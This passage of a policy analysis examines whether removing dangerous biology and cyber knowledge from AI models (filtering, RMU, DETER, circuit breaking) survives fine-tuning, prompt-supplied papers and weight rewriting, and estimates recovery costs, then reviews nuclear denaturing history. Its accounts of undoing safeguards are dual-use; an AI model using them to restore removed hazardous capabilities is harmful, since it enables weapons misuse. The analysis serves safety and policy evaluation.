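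The percentages are small, but they exclude the cost of the training run itself. A provider that has already trained its frontier model on unfiltered data would have to pay for a second run at that scale. It can avoid most of this expense by planning ahead. With reserved weights, one run produces both a full model and a limited copy with those weights set to zero. Rathi and Radford suggest training on filtered data first and adding the sensitive material later for trusted users. They think this would be reasonably cheap for a developer, because filtering achieves most of its effect early in training.

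### How much biology goes with medicine

Glarou and Jaggi give the most direct comparison of side effects, because they tested four methods on models of the same design. The table shows their results for models with about one billion weights. Each figure is the change in loss compared with a model trained on all the data, so a higher number means more damage. For the questions, loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The last column divides the damage to medicine by the damage to biology.

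| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 2.9 |
| Filtering tokens | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 3.0 |
| RMU, after filtering documents | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 4.2 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 6.9 |

The scale is logarithmic. With DETER, the model typically gives each token of a correct medical answer less than 2% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. The figure is about 55% for biology and about 85% for general questions. DETER is the most selective of the four by this measure, but the model still loses nearly half its confidence in correct answers to school and college biology questions.

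The filter accounts for 0.44 of the 0.59 added to the biology loss. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch 99% of medical documents, and as a result only 45% of the documents it removes are medical. Suppression, applied to the filtered model, adds the other 0.15, and it adds 2.82 to the medical loss. RMU, applied to the same model, adds 0.69 to the biology loss and 3.42 to the medical loss. A more accurate filter would probably preserve more biology knowledge than gentler suppression would.

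Token filtering looks worse here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi hid 20% of all tokens at this size, about twice the share their classifier picked out at its most accurate threshold. They also trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Selectivity seems to improve with model size. Suppression added 0.52 to the biology loss in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, and less at each larger size. Part of the last improvement may come from the weaker suppression used on the one-billion-weight model.

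### What a health ministry would lose

A real provider would remove a much smaller body of knowledge than all of medicine, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, so the damage to biology as a whole would probably be smaller than in these experiments. But the damage is greatest in fields close to the target. In Glarou and Jaggi's biology tests, suppression did the most harm to research in fields next to medicine, such as immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. If the target is dangerous virology, the closest field is the rest of virology, which a health ministry needs to track an outbreak or choose a vaccine.

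Some knowledge has both harmful and beneficial uses. Li and colleagues count viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, among their hazardous topics, though they acknowledge the benefits for gene therapy. They also include reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic sequence, which flu vaccine makers also use. They tried to choose questions mainly about offensive knowledge and to spare protective subjects such as laboratory safety, but choosing questions carefully cannot separate the harmful and beneficial uses of the same technique.

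Removing a subject from a model also requires deciding what the subject includes. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine includes virology, immunology and human anatomy, and excludes public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. That is a reasonable list for an experiment. In the proposal, the provider would decide which topics to remove, and the recipient's doctors would have to use the resulting model. A provider that is more worried about weapons than about poor answers in a foreign clinic has a strong incentive to remove more topics.

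The researchers' common answer to this difficulty is to keep two models. Li and colleagues would serve the unlearned model to everyday users and the full one to approved users such as virology researchers. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, suggest similar arrangements. This does not help an excluded state, because the provider has already decided not to trust it with the full model. The state's virologists would have to use the unlearned model, which is meant for users who do not need virology.

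Gaps in a model's knowledge can also lead it to answer badly instead of declining to answer. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still responded to medical questions, and one response described dry lips as a possible sign of cancer or heart disease. Developers can train a model to decline such questions. After that training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

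Even in the better result, the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease because they had learned little about either, though they could tell medicine from other subjects. Such a model can refuse all medical questions but can't single out the dangerous ones.

### Knowledge and skills

A ministry could fill some of the gaps in the model's knowledge by having it read the ministry's own virology manuals. O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. The filter had withheld facts but left the models able to read a scientific text and reason from it. That ability would be as useful to a weapons programme with the relevant literature as to a vaccine institute.

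O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, which a developer can find and leave out. They contrast this with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular knowledge and which filtering out toxic text does not reliably prevent.

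General skills are difficult to filter for a related reason. Planning, for example, appears in recipes, building schedules, battle histories and computer programs, so a developer who removed every text that showed any planning would have little left to train on. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem with their method. Their classifier identifies tokens *about* medicine, whereas the ideal filter would identify tokens that make the model *better* at medicine, some of which may not mention medicine.

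Some skills can be removed from a model without removing closely related ones. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, then removed multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. The most successful unlearning method left accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. But multiplication problems are easy to recognise, and a model can add without knowing how to multiply. Few of the skills that worry governments are as easy to recognise or as separable from the skills a model should keep.

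Strong general skills can also make missing knowledge matter less. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents that slip past a filter, or from examples in a prompt. The largest models in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so it is still unknown whether this would happen with the models a provider would most like to share.

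### Why cyber ability is harder to remove

Filtering training data is a fairly good way to keep knowledge of pathogens out of a model. Scientists have to discover in a laboratory whether a given mutation helps a virus spread, and a model that has never read the result usually cannot work it out. The relevant papers also form a recognisable literature.

Hacking depends much more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it will do with an input that the author did not expect, and try it. A programmer does the same things to fix an ordinary bug. The model learns these skills from all the code in its training data, and a developer who removed that code would lose one of the most useful abilities of a general model.

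A developer could still leave published attack code and accounts of known flaws out of the training data. The model would then know fewer attacks, but it could look up the missing ones or find new ones. It could also test an attack within seconds by running the code, whereas testing a guess about a biological virus takes longer.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible fits this pattern. A web browser helped the model a lot in biology but hardly at all in hacking.

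Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since CUT lowered the cybersecurity score to chance and spared college computer science. But a multiple-choice test mostly measures what a model knows. A model could fail questions about well-known hacking tools and still find a mistake in a program it has never seen. The unlearning also destroyed much of the model's knowledge of computer security, which the recipient's own defenders need. Li and colleagues accept that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

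Removing dangerous knowledge may therefore help a provider that mainly fears biological weapons, though it would make the model somewhat less useful to the recipient's virologists. A provider that mainly fears cyberattacks would have to share a model that is worse at programming in general, or keep the weights and offer hosted access.

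## Whether the limits survive fine-tuning

A provider can remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model before handing over the weights, but it cannot stop the recipient from training the model on virology papers afterward. Enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the third premise depends on how much fine-tuning is needed and whether an excluded state can do it.

### Measuring tamper resistance

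Tamper resistance is the least training that brings a removed capability back. Researchers often count this training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once on a batch of text. If *t<sub>A</sub>* is the number of steps that an attack *A* needs to bring the error on the removed subject below some threshold, then

resistance = min *t<sub>A</sub>*, over all attacks *A* that the recipient could carry out

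An attack here means any way of altering the weights to recover the capability. Attacks differ in the text they use, which weights they adjust and by how much. The formula takes the minimum because the recipient needs only one attack that works.

Researchers can try only some of the possible fine-tuning attacks. If the fastest one they find removes a model's limits in 500 steps, the model's true resistance is 500 steps or fewer. A provider wants to know that no attack will work in fewer than a certain number of steps, and these experiments cannot establish that.

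Many published tests are also short. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies of attempts to recover dangerous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. The longest attack in each study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. Most tests use only fine-tuning, although there are other ways to weaken a safeguard, such as merging the model with another or deleting some of its weights. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has yet systematically tried these other attacks against methods designed to resist tampering.

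The threshold for calling a capability recovered affects measured resistance to fine-tuning as much as the attack does. A model may learn to predict the next word of a medical article long before it can answer a medical question, so a researcher who tests for next-word prediction will report much lower resistance than one who tests for question answering.

### Unlearning is quickly undone

Unlearning, which alters a finished model, does badly by all of these measures. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading methods. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The few models that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and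 fluency.

Glarou and Jaggi found that a short fine-tuning attack undid almost all the effect of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. They applied RMU to a model with 521 million weights, after already filtering medical text out of its training data. Filtering alone had made the model's loss on medical questions 1.37 higher than an unfiltered model's, and RMU widened that gap to 5.35. They then fine-tuned the model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. After 160,000 tokens, or about four steps, the gap had fallen to 1.63, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model without RMU after a similar amount of training.

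A model can therefore perform very poorly in a restricted subject when delivered and still recover quickly with fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found a starker case when they varied DETER, their method of training a model against medicine during pretraining. One version raised the loss on PubMed text by 10.99 and another by only 0.47, yet both needed about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning to recover as a model limited only by filtering. A provider that tested the two versions by asking medical questions would wrongly conclude that the first was much safer to share.

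Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to regain the missing knowledge. The share fell with model size for both filtering and RMU, but faster for RMU. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, undoing RMU took two-thirds as much text as undoing the filtering of whole documents, and a thirteenth as much as undoing the removal of individual tokens.

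An honest recipient may even undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that also disrupts the activations produced by dangerous text. They fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology, and the protection quickly stopped working. A health ministry that adapted such a model to a local language might remove the limit without anyone noticing. Fine-tuning on the same articles left the filtered models' biological knowledge unchanged.

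Lee and colleagues propose distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network, which should make the limits last longer. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee's experiments only went up to 500 million weights and 500 steps of attack.

### Ten thousand steps in *Deep Ignorance*

The best evidence for a durable limit comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights. The researchers attacked these models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP benchmark's collection of papers on dangerous biology, which had also supplied the key terms for their filter. They trained each model on the whole collection twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps. In some runs they adjusted every weight, and in others only a small set of added weights.

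The filtered models resisted this attack far better than the unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over the best post-training methods. They did not run a longer attack, and they say other attacks would probably extract more.

The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with, however. On the questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, it scored 43%, against 35% for the most heavily filtered model and 25% for guessing. When the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers, the two models scored 36% and 24%, respectively. The experiment therefore shows that it is hard to restore a modest amount of knowledge to a relatively weak model by fine-tuning. An unfiltered frontier model would have far more knowledge and might also learn faster from each paper.

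O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the limit by adding false information. They had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but on others it often increased the model's score. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Recipients are probably better off without this method, since a model trained to be wrong about viruses would be riskier for a vaccine institute than one that knew little about them.

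### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

Someone with the relevant papers may not need to fine-tune, because the filtered models can still use an abstract placed in the prompt. An agent with web search can find such text itself.

Circuit breaking helps here because it interferes with the model's use of dangerous text as well as its recall. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did poorly even when they were given text containing the answer. But fine-tuning can undo this protection, as it can with other unlearning methods. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

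How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can look up a fact with the model's help could often look it up without the model. But finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and they think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If it is, a filtered model would be bad at finding relevant papers even with a search tool. A state can avoid this problem by having its own virologists choose the papers.

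### Why two filtering experiments disagree

Filtering looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's results than in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion weights, recovered after only 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text, or two to three steps. With DETER, recovery took 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 steps. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still resisting after thousands of times as much text as the 0.10 million tokens.

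Most of the difference probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Their filtered model's loss started only 0.21 above this target. Much of a medical article's predictability comes from its vocabulary, layout and style, which a model can learn from a few hundred pages.

Medical knowledge had not returned by then. When the PubMed loss had fully recovered in the model with 521 million weights, the loss on medical questions was still 1.54 higher than in the unfiltered model, so the filtered model typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered one did. O'Brien and colleagues tested recovery with questions about specific facts, which is a much harder standard.

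The subjects also differ in breadth. Medical language appears in news reports, novels and biology textbooks, so a model trained without medical documents still learns much that helps it predict medical text. The knowledge in the WMDP questions is narrower and more precise. A model can learn how scientists write about viruses without learning which mutation had a particular effect.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on about 80 tokens per weight, while Glarou and Jaggi used about 20. An unfiltered model trained on less text is easier for its filtered counterpart to match. Nobody has run both tests on the same pair of models, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

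The comparisons within Glarou and Jaggi's paper are more informative than the absolute numbers, because every model faced the same test. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But larger models also cost more to train, and relative to that cost DETER's resistance did not grow:

| Weights | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, DETER | DETER's figure as a share of pretraining tokens |
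|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

The largest model received weaker suppression than the others, so the last row may understate what DETER can do. Still, in every case a recipient could reverse the effect on PubMed text with less than 0.02% of the text used to train the model.

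DETER resisted the attack longer on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest DETER model to 16 million tokens, and it was still worse at medicine than the model with filtering alone. By then, however, it had no advantage over a model whose developers had removed individual medical tokens.

There is little evidence from larger models. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where data filtering was ineffective. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, which makes it hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI applied it too lightly.

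### Identical answers from different weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) raises a more basic objection. It proves that removing information from a model cannot guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it, and it uses O'Brien and colleagues' models to show that the problem also arises in practice.

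The argument starts from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Take a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its input *x* by both:

output = *a* × *b* × *x*

Suppose the dangerous skill is to return *x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1. A model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 always outputs 0, and so does a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, so no test of their answers could tell them apart.

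The two models respond differently to fine-tuning from the first step. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first model, raising *a* reduces the error because *b* passes the change on to the output. With a suitable step size, one step takes *a* to 1, and the model has the skill perfectly. In the second model, changing either weight alone has no effect because the other is still zero, so ordinary training changes neither.

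The speed of relearning therefore depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on what the model knows, and the recipient can rearrange the weights before retraining. A guarantee based only on the missing knowledge would have to hold for the fastest arrangement the recipient can reach, and in the first tiny model that takes a single step.

To test this on real models, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model without changing its outputs, which required no training or data. They then fine-tuned the original and rewritten versions on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, and did the same with the unfiltered model. They held out another 100 questions to test whether the models had learned anything beyond the answers they were shown. The table gives averages over three runs.

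| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |

After rewriting, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. On the held-out questions, the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6.

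Rosati and colleagues also did the reverse, rewriting the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one. Its held-out accuracy fell to 42.7%. A provider could use this method to make a model that retains all its dangerous knowledge look resistant, but a recipient who knew about it could rewrite the weights again. In a much smaller language model that had undergone unlearning, rewriting cut the time to recovery from 280 steps to 25, though this comparison comes from a single run.

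At one point Rosati and colleagues call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights were arranged. Their results do not fully support this. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation, and the unfiltered model still did better on the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge. They also did not look for an arrangement that made the unfiltered model learn faster, so they compared an improved filtered model with an unimproved unfiltered one.

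The test has only 100 held-out questions, so a difference of 6 points could be largely chance. A model can also guess some of the answers from the wording of the options. Always choosing the longest answer would score about as well as the original filtered model did after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore be skill at multiple-choice tests.

The attack was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', and it used the simplest training algorithm, for which the effect of rewriting is easiest to predict. Other algorithms scale their adjustments differently and may gain less from rewriting. So it is unclear whether rewriting would have helped in the 10,000-step attack.

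The mathematical point does not depend on any of this. Rosati and colleagues present it as a limit on what a provider can guarantee, and they accept that filtering may still slow an attack. This limit is serious for a provider deciding whether to hand over weights. The provider can report that its own testers failed to restore the knowledge in 10,000 steps, but it cannot infer from the model's lack of that knowledge that a foreign laboratory will need at least that many.

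### What recovery would cost

Suppose the measured figures are right and no better attack exists. The computing needed is still small. A standard estimate for training, which O'Brien and colleagues also start from, is

*C* = 6*PD*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

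Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would finish the fine-tuning in about nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues' runs were less efficient and took about 17 hours on two newer chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would cost roughly $27 to $100. Training the model originally took more than 15,000 chip-hours.

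The same formula gives these times for one H100 at 40% of its top speed:

| Case | Weights | Fine-tuning tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone, to match PubMed loss | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2 seconds |
| DETER, to match PubMed loss | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 33 seconds |
| Longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 300 million | 9 hours |
| Hypothetical large model, same text as *Deep Ignorance* | 1 trillion | 300 million | 53 days |

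A government could run the last case on 100 chips in half a day, for about $4,000. A larger model might need more text than this, or less. If the amount grew in proportion to the original training, as DETER's roughly did, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would correspond to 0.055% of pretraining, or about $170,000 for a model that cost $300 million to train. A state could easily afford either sum, and a well-funded criminal group could afford the second.

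O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is finding good text to train on, because anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands more. The WMDP material cost over $200,000, even though it deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. Putting together a collection that included that knowledge would take people who already understood the subject. How much such a collection would speed up recovery is unknown.

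### Why a state is a different kind of attacker

In most of this research, the assumed threat is a lone misuser who downloads a public model. Nearly all the ways a government differs from that person make the limit weaker.

A state with a veterinary laboratory or a vaccine institute has better data for fine-tuning than a lone misuser. It has journals, notebooks and unpublished results, and staff who can tell a reliable protocol from a mistaken one. The misuser may be able to download thousands of papers but has little idea which ones matter.

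Staff can also check the result. A fine-tuned model may give fluent answers that are wrong, as small models trained to imitate ChatGPT did, and someone without specialist training has no good way to tell whether the recovered knowledge is real. A government can have specialists question the model, test its suggestions in a laboratory and correct the training data where the model fails.

A state can also be more patient than an amateur. The formula for tamper resistance takes the minimum over the attacks that a particular recipient can carry out, so the same model is less resistant when its recipient is more capable. An amateur might try two or three published recipes and give up. If an attempt costs $100, a ministry can make a thousand for $100,000, and it can hire engineers to invent new attacks. It can also work for years without risking arrest.

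A lone misuser's one advantage is being able to use models that other people have already modified. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of public language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one skilled person has restored a capability and posted the weights, others can use them without repeating the work. Transferring a model to a single government avoids this unless the model leaks, and a state that had restored the knowledge would have good reason to keep its version secret.

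A state with the data and experts to restore filtered knowledge could still benefit from the model. Its experts might be few, and a model trained on their knowledge could advise hundreds of less experienced staff at any hour. The model would also bring general abilities in planning, programming and analysing results, which the provider left intact because they make it useful. A defender of filtering might reply that such a state hardly needs the model. This is partly right, because an established weapons programme would gain little from a system that contained only its own scientists' knowledge. Recovery probably matters most for states with competent biologists but no experience of weapons.

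### Which threats the limits delay

Filtering is most useful if the recipient loses control of the model. Someone who steals a copy from a ministry gets a system with little knowledge of dangerous pathogens. To add that knowledge, they would have to find the data, run the training and judge the result, and many would fail. Filtering also gives some protection against an official who misuses the model without the government's backing and would need colleagues' help to restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning for legitimate purposes does not weaken the limit, which is a clear advantage over unlearning.

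Filtering delays a government that wants to restore the removed knowledge, because the government has to collect data and experiment first. This could take months if it has to build up expertise, and perhaps days if it already has suitable text. Fine-tuning takes place on the recipient's own machines and leaves no trace outside them, so the provider would not know it had started and could hardly use the delay to respond.

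The recipient may face no delay at all for facts in the published literature, since it can put them in the prompt. This evidence also gives no reassurance about hacking, because most of the danger there comes from general programming skill, which the provider never removed.

The third premise therefore holds for careless users and many individual criminals, but not for a determined state. A provider should share a filtered model with a government only if it could accept that government having the unfiltered version, or is confident that the government will not try to make one.

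### If the provider keeps the weights

With hosted access, the recipient can no longer choose its method of attack. It cannot alter the weights directly, and it can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers this as a service. The provider then sees the training data and can refuse it, although Casper and colleagues warn that users can disguise harmful examples.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is still useful on a hosted model, because filters on requests and answers will miss some clever prompts. When they do, a model that never learned the material has less of it to output.

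Hosting also makes one weakness of filtering useful. A filtered model can use facts it reads in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect it to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only. A vaccine institute in an excluded state could then get help with virology while the rest of its government used the same model without the database. The provider would have to trust the institute, but it could monitor the institute's use of the database and cut off access if something went wrong.

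Some schemes fall between hosting a model and handing over its weights. In a split deployment, the recipient runs most of the model's layers and the provider keeps the rest. This slows the model down, because the two sides must exchange data for every token. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct the provider's layers if there are few of them, at least in the small models researchers have tested, and that nobody knows how much of a large model the provider would have to keep to prevent this.

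Another scheme would lock the model to approved chips, which requires specialised, secure hardware that many recipients lack. A third would give the recipient encrypted weights that work only on inputs the provider has encrypted. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth the size of even a small language model a ministry might want to use.

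## Earlier cases of sharing a weakened version of a strategic technology

Governments have tried before to share a strategic technology while holding back its dangerous part. Since 1946, the United States has offered other countries nuclear fuel, satellite navigation, encryption software and AI chips in deliberately limited forms. These cases give some evidence, which laboratory tests on AI models cannot, about whether governments with their own interests will accept such limits and how well the limits hold up over years.

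### Denatured nuclear material

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to plan international control of atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, led the consultants who drafted the plan. They proposed that an international agency run every dangerous activity, such as mining uranium and producing plutonium, and leave nations and companies free to do the rest.

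Uranium-235 and plutonium could each power a reactor or a bomb. The consultants proposed denaturing them by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different number of neutrons. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will still run a reactor but will not explode. For plutonium, the denaturant is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons on its own. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Removing a denaturant takes a large industrial plant because isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions.

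According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants believed that denatured material would serve peaceful purposes about as well as pure material. They thought a country that seized the fuel of a denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, which would give others time to respond. They also warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in bombs, and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

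The public paid more attention to the promise than to the warning. *Time* called the short passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. Twelve days after the plan came out, twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a clarification, which appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They denied "that a system of control based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety". Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but a country that already had a plant might need only months. They added that in some cases denaturing would make a bomb less powerful but would not prevent a country from building one.

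Some of them also had doubts because they knew of better bomb designs that might overcome the problem with plutonium-240, according to NuclearPolicy101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021). These designs were secret, so outsiders kept trusting denatured plutonium long after scientists at the weapons laboratories had stopped.

*Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) traces how it became known that plutonium from used reactor fuel could be made into weapons. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that people had "dangerously exaggerated" how much protection this kind of plutonium offered against weapons use. The warning had little effect. When West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, it argued that such plutonium would not make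 effective weapons.

In 1976 a research team that included Jones found two declassified memos from 1945. The memos implied that even a Nagasaki-type bomb that went off too early would explode with the force of about a thousand tons of TNT. The US energy agency tried to reclassify them. When that proved impossible, it arranged briefings at which a weapons scientist called the idea of denatured plutonium "fallacious". In 1977 the government disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

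Some people in the nuclear industry still dispute how much this matters. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has argued that such plutonium is so hard to use that no country would choose it. Jones replies that a country without better plutonium is choosing between a poor bomb material and no bomb.

Denaturing was a sounder idea for uranium than for plutonium. The low-enriched uranium that power reactors use can't make a practical bomb, so a state that wants one has to enrich the uranium further, in a plant that inspectors or spies may find.

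Nobody learned whether other countries would have accepted the scheme. Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no state could veto. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and the talks failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure overdetermined, since the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Denaturing could not have resolved the distrust or the conflicting interests.

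### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had found a way to protect the uranium by diluting it in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full to make one bomb.

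Strauss and Eisenhower had not considered what would come out of the reactors. As a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A country could therefore receive fuel that was useless for weapons and produce weapons-usable material by using it as intended. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), Soviet officials raised this objection in private talks in March 1954.

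In 1956 US negotiators proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors hand their used fuel to the IAEA for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and the United States gave way to avoid endangering the new agency. Meanwhile, France had told a conference in Geneva all it knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel. NuclearPolicy101 lists nine places whose weapons efforts benefited from this sharing. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea went on to build bombs, and the other five are South Korea, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Taiwan.

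India's case is the best documented. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. According to Abraham and Ramana, the Canadian agreement required India to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", and the United States attached a similar condition to the heavy water. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the US embassy in New Delhi, Schneider (1974) recalls that in 1970 the United States had sent India a written reminder of its pledge. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

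The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Abraham and Ramana think the pledge was one reason for the name, and point out that a "peaceful" explosion does not differ technically from any other.

Only a promise restricted India's use of the CIRUS reactor, which ran on natural uranium and was well suited to making plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on both the reactor and its heavy water as weak. A licence that forbids a ministry to fine-tune a model would also rely on a promise, and compliance would be harder to check.

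### The treaty bargain and "nuclear apartheid"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made peaceful sharing an explicit exchange. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

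Article IV does not mention uranium enrichment, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right covers it. The question matters because of how enrichment works. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%. The early stages take most of the effort, because so much uranium-238 has to be removed. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the shares are:

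| Enriched to | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 4% (power reactor fuel) | 66% |
| 20% (the upper limit of "low-enriched") | 90% |

A state needs an enrichment plant to turn reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium, but about two-thirds of the enrichment work has already been done. Supplying fuel at low enrichment therefore prevents its use in weapons only if suppliers also control access to enrichment technology. Iran has long defended its own enrichment plants by citing Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

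India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bidwai (1998), in *India has shot itself in the head*, recalls that India gave principled and universal reasons in 1968 and called for rapid nuclear disarmament. After India tested five more devices in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended its position in Foreign Affairs. His article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), argued that the treaty legitimised the nuclear weapons of five countries while calling on all others to disarm. India, meanwhile, lay between two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. Singh asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

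Critics in India thought this was a pretext. Bidwai blamed the ruling party's jingoism, and a writer in Himal Southasian dismissed talk of an anti-imperialist bomb that would fight nuclear apartheid. Singh's essay argues from both equality and security, and it is hard to know how much the equality argument influenced the decision. A more generous supply of reactors would have addressed neither argument. India was already receiving reactors when it refused to join the treaty, and it objected to the status the treaty gave it.

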